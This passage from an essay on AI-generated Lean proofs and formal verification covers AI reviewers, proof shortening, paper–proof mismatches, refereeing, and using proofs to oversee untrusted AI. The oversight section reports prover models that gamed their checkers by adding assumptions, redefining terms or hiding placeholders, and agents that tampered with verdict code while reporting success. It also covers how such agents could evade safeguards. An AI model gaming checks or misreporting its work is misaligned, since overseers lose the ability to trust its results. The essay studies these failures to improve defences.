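These models are now out of date, and the test may make them look worse than they are. An author may have revised a version only to change a name, and nobody has tested Mathlib's experts on the same task with the same information. Still, the agents' tendency to approve is a serious fault in a reviewer, because it leaves people with almost all the work.

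Lean Pool has used AI reviewers, which have found unfaithful statements, missing attribution and duplicate definitions. Most of their reports recommended acceptance, and some projects joined the archive even after the reviewers had requested changes. These outcomes don't measure accuracy, because nobody independently checked which verdicts were right. The reviews can also be expensive. The median price estimate per report was $0.20 for 285 earlier reports and about $89 for six newer ones, although the newer figure is an equivalent list price, not what anyone paid. The project later redesigned the service and then paused it.

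### AI as a proof shortener

Shortening proofs, which Lean users call "golfing", is a safer job for AI. If the statement and its definitions stay the same, the kernel can recheck each new version, and the worst outcome is a proof that is slow or unreadable. Golfing cut the sphere-packing proof that Hales describes from about 500,000 lines to about 200,000.

Fewer lines don't always mean less work for the computer. Ilin's paper compares the time needed to build all of Lean Pool before and after several changes:

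| Change | Lines removed | Build time |
|---|---|---|
| Shortening proofs across the library | 45,217 | 3.3% less |
| Shortening by contributors | 12,515 | 5.4% more |
| Simplifying proofs that rely on heavy calculation | 513 | 3.6% less |
| Replacing code that was slow to compile | 54,965 | 5.8% less |

Removing 513 well-chosen lines saved slightly more build time than removing 45,217 others. Each figure comes from a single pair of builds, so the small differences may not be reliable, but line count is clearly a poor measure of how long code takes to build.

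The critic of merely true proposes accepting a rewrite automatically if it lowers a combined score:

score = log T + log V + log(t₁² + t₂² + …) + log C

Here T is the total length of the code, V is the number of style violations, t₁, t₂ and so on are the lengths of the individual proofs, and C is the computing time. Squaring the lengths rewards authors for splitting up long proofs. One proof of length 100 adds 10,000 to the sum, while two of length 50 add only 5,000.

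An agent could easily exploit this score. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so code with no style violations would get a perfect score however long or slow it was. Adding 1 to V would fix that, but the author expects that the code that scores best on any such measure would be strange in unforeseen ways. The score also doesn't measure generality. `double_le` would score well because it is short, quick to check and free of style violations, so a person would still have to notice that Mathlib doesn't need it.

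## Deciding what a checked but unread proof is worth

Mathlib's reviewers read proofs closely, but most people who use a machine-checked theorem will never read its proof. The proof's value to them depends on what they need it for. An engineer who uses the theorem in a calculation only needs it to be true. A mathematician who borrows a lemma from the accompanying paper also needs the paper to be right. Anyone who hopes to use the same ideas to solve the next problem needs to understand why the theorem holds.

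If the formal statement faithfully expresses the theorem and several checkers accept the proof, a reader has excellent evidence that the theorem is true. This is much weaker evidence that the paper is right, and it doesn't explain why the theorem is true.

### When the Lean proof and the written proof differ

The expression x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a proof of this fact that factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write the same argument in Lean. That factorization is wrong, because at x = 0 it equals −1 and the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT's Lean proof used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. The theorem is true, but a reader would be mistaken to take Lean's acceptance as evidence that the written proof is correct.

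In another test, the written proof and ChatGPT's Lean proof were both correct but used different arguments. The claim was that if A is a symmetric matrix of real numbers, the diagonal entries of A² add up to at least zero. The written proof first changes coordinates so that A has zeros off the diagonal. The Lean proof skips this step. The sum is Σ aᵢⱼaⱼᵢ, which equals the sum of squares Σ aᵢⱼ² because A is symmetric.

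Both outcomes are possible because an agent keeps revising its Lean code until the checker accepts a proof of the statement, and nothing in this loop compares that proof with the written one. If the written proof is wrong, the agent can succeed only by departing from it.

The same thing happened in a much larger proof. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up" under a suitable outside force, and released both a paper and a Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues found two places where the paper and the Lean code prove different things. One is an estimate for the solution N⁻¹F of a differential equation with input F:

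paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄  Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here ‖F‖ₘ measures the size of F and its derivatives up to order m, and C and K are constants that may depend on m. The Lean version is weaker because it needs one more derivative of the input. The difference comes from an infinite series over pairs of whole numbers. The terms shrink like the inverse third power of the distance from zero in the paper and the inverse fourth power in the Lean proof. Any power above 2 makes such a series converge, so the paper's estimate looks right, but Lean hasn't checked it.

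The other mismatch is in the proof that two solutions of the equations must be the same. The paper bounds a pressure term using only the size of the difference between the two velocities, while the Lean bound also uses how quickly that difference varies from place to place. The paper relies on a theorem from the literature here, and the Lean proof replaces it with a fact that is easier to prove from scratch.

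Neither mismatch affects the final theorem. Lean checked a complete proof of blow-up that uses its own versions of these estimates. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the theorem is correct and don't claim that the paper contains an error. The mismatches matter to anyone who wants to use the paper's four-derivative estimate elsewhere, because they have to check the written argument by hand.

AI can help find such differences. When Bastounis and colleagues told ChatGPT which estimate worried them, it described each mismatch in under four minutes. That was an easy test, because they had already told it where to look. Nobody has measured how many mismatches an AI system would miss or invent when checking a whole paper.

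### What the theorem about ambiguity implies

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of translation. It starts from definitions that may not define anything. Suppose a textbook defines m as the smallest natural number that is not the sum of two natural numbers, and then remarks that (m + 1)² = m² + 2m + 1. The algebra is fine, but m doesn't exist, because every n equals n + 0. Lean accepts a translation anyway:

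```
import Mathlib

noncomputable def m : ℕ := sInf {n : ℕ | ∀ x y : ℕ, x + y ≠ n}

example : (m + 1) ^ 2 = m ^ 2 + 2 * m + 1 := by ring
```

Mathlib's `sInf` gives the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. The code therefore sets m to 0 when the set is empty. In the textbook, m never has that value, so a faithful translator would have refused to add it.

It is easy to see that m doesn't exist in this example, but in general it can be impossibly hard. Suppose the text instead defines m as the smallest n for which some polynomial equation, with n and at least nine other variables, has no solution in natural numbers. The theorem is that no computer program can decide, for every such polynomial, whether m exists, even if the program could solve the halting problem. That problem is to determine whether a given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved that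 no program can do this in every case. More elaborate definitions make the task harder without limit. Bastounis and colleagues summarize this by calling faithful autoformalization harder than any computational problem.

The theorem rules out a translator that responds to every possible text with either a faithful translation or a correct refusal, but it implies very little about any particular paper. Similarly, no program can decide whether an arbitrary mathematical claim has a proof, yet AI systems prove many theorems. A translator can also report that it could not decide, or state the existence of m as a separate claim for the author to prove. The theorem gives no reason to prefer human translators, who face the same question about whether m exists.

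It also doesn't explain the Navier–Stokes mismatches. The paper's two estimates were clear. The AI system proved something else because its goal was a complete Lean proof, which didn't require those exact estimates.

### Proof as a social process

A correct paper can still be useless to a reader who can't follow it. The best-known argument about this, from De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), is that a proof is a message. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by explaining its proof to colleagues, circulating drafts, refereeing it, restating it in their own terms, generalizing it and using it in other work. A proof alone doesn't settle whether a theorem is true. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. In another case, American and Japanese researchers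 published contradictory results about the same object, and neither group could find the mistake in the other's proof.

De Millo and colleagues argued that formal proofs about programs are too long and dull for anyone to read, discuss or build on, so people can't come to believe them gradually. They concluded that program verification was bound to fail. That prediction has not held up. Microsoft and Amazon now use verified cryptography, and its users want it to work correctly and aren't trying to learn from it.

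After OpenAI's October release, two of the three authors returned to the subject in *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026). They call the release industrial pollution and make three objections to machine-checked mathematics.

The objection from specification is that someone has to check the definitions. Leonhard Euler's formula V − E + F = 2 relates the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a solid. It fails for a solid shaped like a picture frame, where the total is 0, and for a cube with a hollow inside, where it is 4. Mathematicians took about a century to work out which solids the formula covers. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, add the philosopher James Fetzer's 1988 point that formal proof relates only formal objects. A machine can check that a formal statement matches an informal question only if it has a formal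 version of the question, and someone then has to check that version.

This is a good reason for statement audits, but the example also shows how a checker can help. A sound kernel would have rejected any proof of Euler's formula for all solids, since the formula fails for picture frames, so attempting a formal proof would have forced mathematicians to find the missing condition. DeMillo and Lipton predict that for truly interesting theorems, definitions will never settle and provers will always report failure. The formal proofs of the four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture contradict this.

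The regress objection is that the checker is software too, with its own trusted base. DeMillo and Lipton's concern is legitimate, but they get some details wrong. They say a reader has to trust the AI's own reasoning, but the kernel applies the same rules however somebody found the proof. They also blame shared blind spots for the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, but the two checkers had unrelated bugs. They are right that one false theorem in a library could undermine everything built on it. However, after fixing a kernel, people can rerun it on all of Mathlib within minutes, and a proof that exploited the bug will fail. Mathematicians have no comparable way to recheck ordinary papers that cite a wrong lemma.

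DeMillo and Lipton's strongest objection is about utility. Even when the statement, the checker and the proof are all perfect, their reply is "So what?" An unreadable proof provides one bit of information, verified or not verified, and no technique that a graduate student could apply to another problem.

Knowing only that a theorem is true can still be very valuable. Many theorems in number theory begin with "if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true". A checked proof of the hypothesis, even one nobody had read, would let anyone who wants their conclusions drop the condition. DeMillo and Lipton answer that such theorems are already valuable without the proof and that nobody systematically goes back to remove the "if". That may be true, but someone who needs the conclusion would still be better off having it without the condition.

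For research, though, an answer without an explanation leaves out most of what mathematicians want. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that understanding and usefulness can't be separated, because people need understanding to work out which questions to ask. On this view, a collection of true but unexplained theorems would be less useful than it looks, even to people who care only about applications.

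Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, makes a different complaint in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Friedman believes theorems that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". For Friedman, a mathematician knows that a theorem is true only after studying the proof and being convinced by it. Friedman describes a proof as a dialogue in which a sceptic raises objections until the prover has answered them all. Lean's mechanical checking serves the sceptic's purpose, but someone who reads only the result hasn't taken part in the dialogue.

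If Lean checks a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, most people will know that the hypothesis is true on Lean's authority. Mathematicians already accept most of the theorems they cite on authority, since few reread every proof they rely on. Lean is an unusual authority because anyone with a big enough computer can repeat its check, including with a program written by a different author.

### What refereeing misses

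Hales values mathematics most for its consistency and its reliability in supporting science and civilization. For someone with that priority, a machine-checked proof is valuable even if it is hard to read. Hales's experience with the Kepler conjecture helps explain this view. Hales announced a proof in 1998, and after years of work the referees reported that they were 99% certain of it but couldn't check all the computations, a question the formal proof later settled.

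*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) tells this story in a history of how mathematicians have decided that proofs are correct. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist writing as an outsider, gives several other examples of errors and gaps that survived publication. Vladimir Voevodsky discovered that a key lemma in one of his important papers was wrong years after he had published it. Mathematicians announced in 1983 that the classification of finite simple groups was complete, but one case remained open until 2004 and took more than 1,200 pages to close. Refereeing can also work very well, as when Nick Katz's questions as a referee exposed the gap in Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

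Formalizing a proof exposes gaps because authors have to write down every step. Fukui had submitted a paper claiming that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer thought it was probably wrong, couldn't say where, and suggested formalizing it in Lean. Fukui did so, with AI agents writing most of the code, and found that one step needed an assumption the paper hadn't proved. Fukui had shown that a polynomial wasn't the square of another polynomial, and had concluded that its values were never squares. That inference fails for t² + 1, which isn't the square of a polynomial but equals 1, a square, at t = 0.

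Professional work has gaps too. Carneiro found an error in a published lemma while formalizing Lean's own theory. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* includes 25 notes on gaps, and the team had to repair several formal statements before completing the main induction. A gap isn't always an error, since authors often leave out steps that an expert can supply. These individual cases don't establish how often refereed papers are wrong, but they show that refereeing is not a reliable way to check a long proof.

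### Two results from the same company

Kallel and El Louadi compare two of OpenAI's earlier results to show what human explanation adds. In May 2026, one of the company's models disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. On the same day, five mathematicians published a short version of the proof that they had checked, and traced its main ideas to earlier work. The result became part of the literature within weeks.

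OpenAI's August release contained ten results with Lean proofs. Four weeks later, people were still arguing about one of them, a counterexample to Alain Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns groups and the algebras built from them. The release's Lean proofs came to 20.6 MB and the statements to only 55.6 KB, about 0.3% of the total. But the statements introduced 218 definitions of their own, and an AI agent had done the only review. Kallel and El Louadi conclude that when proofs are easy to check, the work moves to a few experts who can judge such definitions.

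The comparison only partly supports their conclusion. Critics of the August result argued that its groups fail a condition the conjecture requires. According to Kallel and El Louadi, the Lean statement includes this condition in its standard form. The kernel has therefore already checked that the groups satisfy it, and the objection can succeed only if the kernel is faulty or a definition is wrong. An expert still has to read the statement's 22 definitions, but some of the dispute seems to have been about the part that Lean had already checked.

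### Making a machine-written proof readable

The four-page note that Alpöge released with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis didn't contain the argument. Alpöge wrote that it would take time to master the mathematics around the proof. Fukui calls the difference between what mathematicians have proved and what they can explain an "understanding debt". People began working to understand and explain the proof the day it was released.

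*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) is an illustrated atlas that divides the proof into 14 components in four layers, with links to the matching Lean code. It also summarizes the argument in three steps:

1. Number theory gives an upper bound on certain sums over prime numbers, which holds throughout very long stretches of the number line.
2. Analysis shows that a zero of the zeta function with real part greater than 1/2 would break this bound, so no such zero exists.
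3. A symmetry of the zeta function then rules out the corresponding zeros on the other side, and the remaining ones must lie on the line.

According to the atlas, the hard part is proving the bound in the first step. Lean has separately checked that the hypothesis follows from that bound, so a reader can study the proof of the bound and the derivation of the hypothesis separately. This breakdown is far more useful than the files alone, though nobody could reconstruct the proof from it.

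Another site, *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, draws each of the proof's modules as a rectangle and colours it by area of mathematics. A program assigns the areas, and its labels agree with a language model's reading only about half the time. The map is a good way to explore the files, but it doesn't reliably show which ideas they contain.

One person could conceivably read the whole of the shorter version, from 25 November. At a minute per line, eight hours a day, its 76,000 lines would take about 160 days, while the original 17 million would take nearly a century. But Fukui quotes a note that came with the shorter version: "No mathematician has read it through". AI agents have written a commentary on it, which no person has refereed. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November but still reduced the central inequality to 13 assumptions that it didn't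 prove.

Like the Navier–Stokes paper, such a guide may describe an argument that differs from the one Lean checked, particularly if AI wrote the guide. Links from each step to the code, as in the atlas, at least let a reader compare the two.

Explaining the proof properly will probably take many people. On 24 November three mathematicians proposed a Polymath project, an open online collaboration, with a human-readable proof as one of its goals. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) started a similar effort, *oai-math-revised*, for OpenAI's October papers, which they describe as hard to understand and sometimes missing citations. Anyone from students to professors can contribute.

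Explaining someone else's theorem currently earns little academic credit because it doesn't produce a new theorem. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes giving original "motivated explanations" the kind of credit that new proofs have had. That would reward the explanatory work that AI-written proofs have made scarce, although it may be harder to agree on what counts as a good explanation than on what counts as a proof.

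An AI system's failed attempts may also help. In *Discussion* (Buzzard, 2025), a thread on Lean's online forum, Tao reported that one AI system's intermediate attempts were in some ways more interesting than its final results. Timothy Chow replied that recording every wrong turn can make a paper harder to follow. Authors could avoid this by publishing the full record separately and describing only the most instructive failures in the paper.

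### What journals and referees should require

The thread began with a proposal by the mathematician Emily Riehl that AI-written proofs should not count as proofs until someone has formalized them. Riehl wanted to protect the literature from arguments that look right but aren't. Riehl deliberately set a higher standard for AI than for people, reasoning that a human author can often supply a missing argument and that the theorem is often true even when the written proof contains a mistake.

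Chow worried that the line between human and AI work is unclear, and that a strict rule would encourage people to lie, because an author could avoid months of work in Lean by hiding their use of a language model. This objection was serious in November 2025, but it is weaker now that agents can formalize a long paper in days, at least in fields that Mathlib covers well. In other fields, Tao's suggestion from the same thread is more practical. He proposed formalizing only the most delicate part of the argument and justifying the rest in the usual way.

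A formal proof would still not replace a referee. Fukui divides refereeing into five jobs: checking correctness, checking that the paper proves what it claims, judging its importance, judging whether others can understand it, and allocating credit. Fukui thinks a proof assistant does the first job completely. This is true of the formal theorem but not of the paper's text, as the Navier–Stokes example shows.

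*Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026) shows how an author can close much of this gap. AI agents found the proofs, drafted the text and wrote the Lean code. A file in the paper's repository lists the Lean declarations for each numbered result and proof step, and describes where the formal version differs from the text. The paper also names the cited results that Lean has not checked. The author reports reading the main text in full, reviewing the proofs in the appendix and checking the main Lean definitions and statements.

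A similar list for the Navier–Stokes paper would have revealed the extra derivative. Journals could reasonably ask for the following whenever a paper relies on an AI-written proof:

| What the author supplies | What the referee can do with it |
|---|---|
| A complete Lean proof and a separate statement file | Leave the theorem's proof to the checkers and audit the statement |
| A list matching the text to the Lean code, with any differences | See which written results Lean has checked, and test a sample of the matches |
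| A record of what people wrote, read and checked | Spend most time on the parts that nobody has read |
| An explanation of the main ideas and where they came from | Judge whether other mathematicians can learn from the paper |
| A named person who will answer questions | Find out whether anyone understands the proof |

Most of the last two rows is already normal practice. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, points out that authors have always had to explain which steps are new and which are well known. Journals send back papers that don't, and conferences reject them. DeMillo and Lipton propose a public version of the last row. They challenge AI companies to pick one result, submit it to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send someone to explain it and take questions. This would be a good test of whether anyone understands the proof, but an audience is unlikely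 to find a subtle error during a talk, so it would be a poor test of whether the theorem is true.

If an author can supply only the first row, the result still deserves a public record, and a registry such as Palomar can provide one. A journal has limited space and few referees, so it can reasonably wait for a version that people can learn from.

Prizes raise the same question. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the Riemann hypothesis, requires publication in a suitable outlet, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. Fukui considers these rules outdated for problems that have an agreed formal statement, because a checker can now establish correctness directly. That is a good argument if the prize is only for settling the problem, but the institute still has a reason to wait if the prize is also meant to reward mathematics that other people can use.

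## Using proofs to oversee an AI that may be untrustworthy

Some people who work on AI safety want to use proofs to get reliable work out of AI systems that they don't trust. This is part of a wider problem they call scalable oversight, which is how people or weaker AI systems can supervise a system whose work they can't fully evaluate. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) describes earlier research in which a powerful but untrusted "prover" has to convince a weak "verifier" that the result of a hard computation is correct.

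If you ask a stranger for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 and the stranger answers 83 and 97, you can multiply them yourself, so it doesn't matter whether the stranger is honest. Many important answers are harder to check. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) gives the example of software that looks for ways to attack a computer system. If it finds an attack, anyone can examine it. If it reports that there are none, people may rely on a wrong answer, because they have nothing to check unless the report comes with a formal proof.

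If a person has approved the statement and the checker is sound, an accepted proof establishes the statement, whatever the motives of the proof's author. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) recommends using a language model as "a tireless, fallible generator of candidates" for a checker that isn't an AI.

### Four conditions and three kinds of author

The argument depends on four conditions:

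1. The approved statement covers everything people need, including what the result must not do.
2. The author can't change the statement, its definitions or the list of permitted axioms.
3. The checker rejects every invalid proof, even one designed to fool it.
4. The author can't interfere with the check or with the report of its result.

How hard these conditions are to meet depends on the author. A mistaken author tries to do what people asked but sometimes fails. A reward-seeking author has learned in training to get proofs accepted by any means. A hostile author tries to get a particular false or harmful result accepted.

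| Author | Main danger | What review must add |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | An unfaithful statement or an unfinished proof | A statement audit and a list of axioms |
| Reward-seeking | Any shortcut that the checks allow | A statement the author can't edit, several checkers, and a check that the author can't influence |
| Hostile | A harmful result that satisfies the approved statement | A search for harm that the statement permits, and limits on what the result can do |

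The checks in each row are in addition to those in the rows above it. Nobody can tell for certain which kind of author a model is, and a model might behave differently on different tasks, so a reviewer has to choose the checks based on how much damage a bad result could do.

### Models that learned to cheat

In *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a team at the Chinese company Meituan describes training a model to write Lean proofs by rewarding it for proofs that passed an automatic check. Around the 80th training step, the success rate rose suddenly. The team investigated and found that the model was cheating.

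The check required the file to compile and the target theorem to stay the same, but the model could edit everything around the theorem. The team found nine kinds of cheating, including added assumptions and redefined terms. It then wrote a stricter check and resumed training from step 80. Afterwards it tested both versions of the model on 1,024 training problems:

| Proofs that passed | Model trained with the weak check | Model retrained with the strict check |
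|---|---|---|
| Compiled | 1,003 | 715 |
| Also kept the target theorem | 999 | 702 |
| Also passed the strict check | 286 | 499 |

Of the proofs that had passed the weaker checks, the strict check rejected 71% of the cheating model's and 29% of the retrained model's. Some of the rejected proofs could be valid ones that used a forbidden command, so these figures may overstate the cheating. The retrained model produced far more proofs that passed every check, which suggests that rewarding shortcuts had also made the cheating model worse at the real task.

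In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Bodla and Yang (2026) found a similar problem in DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small model from 2025. They tested it on 659 problems from a university mathematics competition, then listed the axioms behind every proof that compiled. Some proofs depended on a hidden placeholder that a search for the word `sorry` missed.

| Method and attempts per problem | Accepted at first | Left after the audit | Share removed |
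|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts, 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| Independent attempts, 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| Guided search, 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Guided search, 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |

The same audit removed no proofs by two other models. DeepSeek's researchers had already reported that their model exploited a fault in how Lean reported missing proofs. The fault was outside the kernel, and the standard list of axioms exposed every case that Bodla and Yang removed.

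Models that write proofs about programs cheat too. Philipp cites an industrial report of a coding agent that stopped proofs from failing by adding an assumption, and still reported success. Philipp also cites an academic project in which a model learned to get past the verifier by assuming a false statement.

These rates come from particular models and weak checks, so they don't measure how often current coding agents cheat in ordinary projects. But they show that software needs to enforce condition 2, as `comparator` does. This enforcement would stop most of the tricks on Meituan's list. Keeping one check out of training is also worthwhile, because a model that has had thousands of chances to learn what a check misses may pass it by exploiting those gaps.

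### Can a proof assistant withstand a hostile author?

Max von Hippel, who bet that a flawed proof would survive expert review, and Thomas argue in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* that Lean's designers didn't originally build it to keep out malicious agents. Lean lets authors invent notation and change how it reads their files. Mathematicians find this very useful, but as a result, a file may not mean what it appears to mean.

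They also worry that if a laboratory rewards a model whenever Lean accepts its proof, the model may learn to defeat both Lean and any system that monitors for cheating. Such a model could probably fool many people as well. A weak checker could therefore teach a model to deceive, in addition to letting a false theorem through.

The reply is that this is an engineering problem, and that nothing about checking proofs makes it unsolvable. Experts can safely examine the exported file, and Thomas points out that the commands that change how Lean reads a file are distinctive and hard to hide. Thomas hoped that Lean would have a verified kernel, and con-leche has since become part of it.

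Philipp's experiment gives some evidence about both positions. AI agents wrote checkers for the answers of automatic solvers, along with proofs that the checkers were correct. A person reviewed the specifications but none of the generated code or proofs. Other software was supposed to stop the agents from editing an approved specification or hiding an assumption. Philipp then tested the system with deliberately planted defects:

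- None of the 44 attacks on the verified proof checker and the program that validated translations succeeded.
- Before any fixes, 14 of the 17 attacks on the surrounding process succeeded. They included changes to protected specifications, tests that tested nothing and changes to the code that prints the verdict.

After repairs, all 17 failed, but Philipp notes that the repairs may not stop new variants.

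Philipp first tried to use AI agents as attackers, but their safety training made them refuse or stop. Before stopping, one altered the code that prints the verdict, then reported that it had created nothing. Even a cooperating agent tried to bypass a safeguard while tidying up, but another layer of protection stopped it. The reviewer should therefore inspect the files directly, even if the agent's report seems complete.

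The reply therefore looks right about condition 3, since developers can make checkers much harder to fool. Condition 4 needs equal care. In Philipp's system, the safeguards ran under the same computer account as the agents, so a determined agent might have disabled them. It is safer to run the final check on a machine that the author has never been able to write to.

### Harm that the specification permits

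Better engineering of the checker does nothing for condition 1. Consider a specification for a login program:

```
def LoginSpec (correct : String) (login : String → Bool) : Prop :=
  login correct = true

theorem openDoor_ok (correct : String) :
    LoginSpec correct (fun _ => true) := by
  simp [LoginSpec]
```

The specification requires the program to accept the correct password. The program in the theorem accepts every password, and Lean correctly verifies that it meets the specification. Requiring the program to accept the correct password and no other would rule out this program. But the specification would still cover only the program's answer, so a program that also sent each password to a stranger might satisfy it.

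Suppose one in a thousand programs that meet a specification is harmful. An author who makes only honest mistakes will rarely write one, but a hostile author can choose one every time. A gap in the specification that is tolerable with the first author may therefore be disastrous with the second.

Philipp found a gap of this kind in the project's own specification, which required every proof the checker accepted to have a true conclusion. A checker that secretly rejected certain valid proofs would still meet this requirement, and so would one that copied its input somewhere else. Philipp didn't build either checker, but concluded that only a review of the specification could prevent them.

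If the AI author may be hostile, the reviewer should ask what the worst program allowed by the specification would do. Someone other than the AI should write the specification, or at least its prohibitions. The reviewer also has more reason than usual to read the specification before the AI's explanation, since a hostile author could write the explanation to mislead. It still makes sense to run the program with as few permissions as possible, in case the specification missed something.

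### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs about what an AI system will do in the world, not only about the theorems and programs it writes. The best-known proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024), combines a formal model of the relevant part of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark went further and proposed making it illegal to build artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, much as drugs can't go on sale without them.

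Andrew Dickson set out the main objections in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Proofs are about symbols, so a guarantee about a physical system is only as reliable as the model of that system. Dickson's example is the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used a formal tool to show that certain internal errors would not make the software fail, but they had no proof that the rover would land. About half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

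Dickson argues that the threats people worry about most are the hardest to model. To predict from a virus's genes exactly how it would affect a person, one would have to simulate a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A simulation also needs accurate starting data. Researchers at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which alone produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dickson doubts that more advanced AI would solve these problems soon enough to help.

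Proponents reply that the first uses would be much narrower. A commenter on Dickson's post points out that a DNA synthesizer could come with a proof that it will not make the pathogens on a given list. That proof would not require simulating a body, though it would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

Proponents also argue that a proof assistant could check that an AI's bridge design follows engineers' rules, which produce bridges that stand for decades even though engineers can't model every atom. This is a good argument if the designer is trying to build a safe bridge, as the people who have used these rules successfully were. But a hostile designer could look for a weak bridge that satisfies all of the rules.

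A simple bound shows why the model matters so much:

risk of harm ≤ risk allowed by the proof + chance that the model is wrong

If a proof limits the risk to one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the model of the world it relies on is wrong in some important way, the total risk could still be about 1%. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) suggests that a capable system might find such errors. It builds on a theorem that says, roughly, that if a system can choose from a wide enough range of strategies, any useful measure of a goal that differs from the goal itself will sometimes rank a worse strategy above a better one. The paper derives a similar result for imperfect models of the world.

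An inaccurate model can still give a valid bound if it always overestimates the danger. Showing that it does may be practical for a machine with a few moving parts, but it is hard to see how anyone could do so for a whole society. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably Beyond* (2026) proposes that agents learn models whose errors people can measure, but this is only a research plan.

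### From guaranteed safe AI to AI security

Some of the work that followed has narrower aims, and one newsletter on guaranteed safe AI illustrates the change. Its *May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) covers new benchmarks for verified programs, including one on which the models of the time struggled. *Can we secure AI with formal methods* (2025) announced a more explicit focus on AI security, and by the summer of 2026 the newsletter had become *AI Security via Formal Methods* (2026).

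Tegmark has also promoted a narrower use, under the name "vericoding", in which a person writes the specification and AI produces a program with a proof that the program meets it. In *Proofs, Not Prayers*, von Hippel describes a similar plan, called scalable formal oversight, that also includes monitors to check an AI system's actions against formal rules while it works. Von Hippel accepts that the plan helps only with things people can prove or disprove, so it would not stop a model from teaching someone to make a chemical weapon. Companies and their customers would also have to accept the extra cost.

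Meijer (2026), in *Return of the Theorem*, wants to use proofs to oversee AI agents that do business tasks. An agent would have to submit its plan before acting, and software would allow the plan only if it could prove that the plan followed the company's rules. *FormalJudge* (2026) uses a language model to turn a person's intentions into small formal rules, which a solver then checks. This avoids asking one AI system whether another behaved well, but people still have to trust the AI that wrote the rules. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, warns that such translations are usually syntactically valid but often have the wrong meaning.

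According to the survey, monitoring agents while they run is the only one of these approaches with demonstrated use in production, and its guarantees cover only one or a few steps. The survey also describes a study of agents that handle transactions, in which blocking most of the unsafe actions did not reliably lead to a safe result. An agent can follow the rules at every step and still leave a task half finished, for example if it cancels a booking and then can't make the new one.

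Critics don't necessarily object to this narrower work. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for working on the safety of AI systems themselves. The speaker also thinks that people who used only verified tools instead of generally capable AI couldn't compete.

### Which tasks suit the method

The method works best when people can agree on a short specification that stays the same while the AI works. The specification also has to cover the harm they are worried about.

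| Task | What a proof could establish | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Settling a famous conjecture | The conjecture itself | Whether any written explanation is right |
| Implementing an encryption standard | That the program computes what the standard requires | Timing, hardware and the quality of the standard |
| Controlling which files an agent may open | That each request follows the rules | Whether the rules allow too much |
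| Screening orders for DNA | That the machine refuses listed sequences | Whether unlisted sequences are dangerous |
| Finding which laws a company has broken | At most, that a formal rule applies to stated facts | What the laws mean and what the records show |
| Conceptual research on AI safety | Very little | Whether the ideas are any good |

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* gives the legal example of training a model to find violations in hundreds of pages of company records. A formal proof could help with one step of the reasoning, but the model could still misread a document or leave out an inconvenient one.

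AI safety research includes some of the hardest tasks to specify. *Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes experiments, whose results people can measure, from conceptual work, which they can evaluate only by thinking about it. If an untrustworthy AI writes a persuasive but wrong argument about its own safety, a proof assistant can check any theorem in the argument, but not whether the theorem's assumptions describe the AI.
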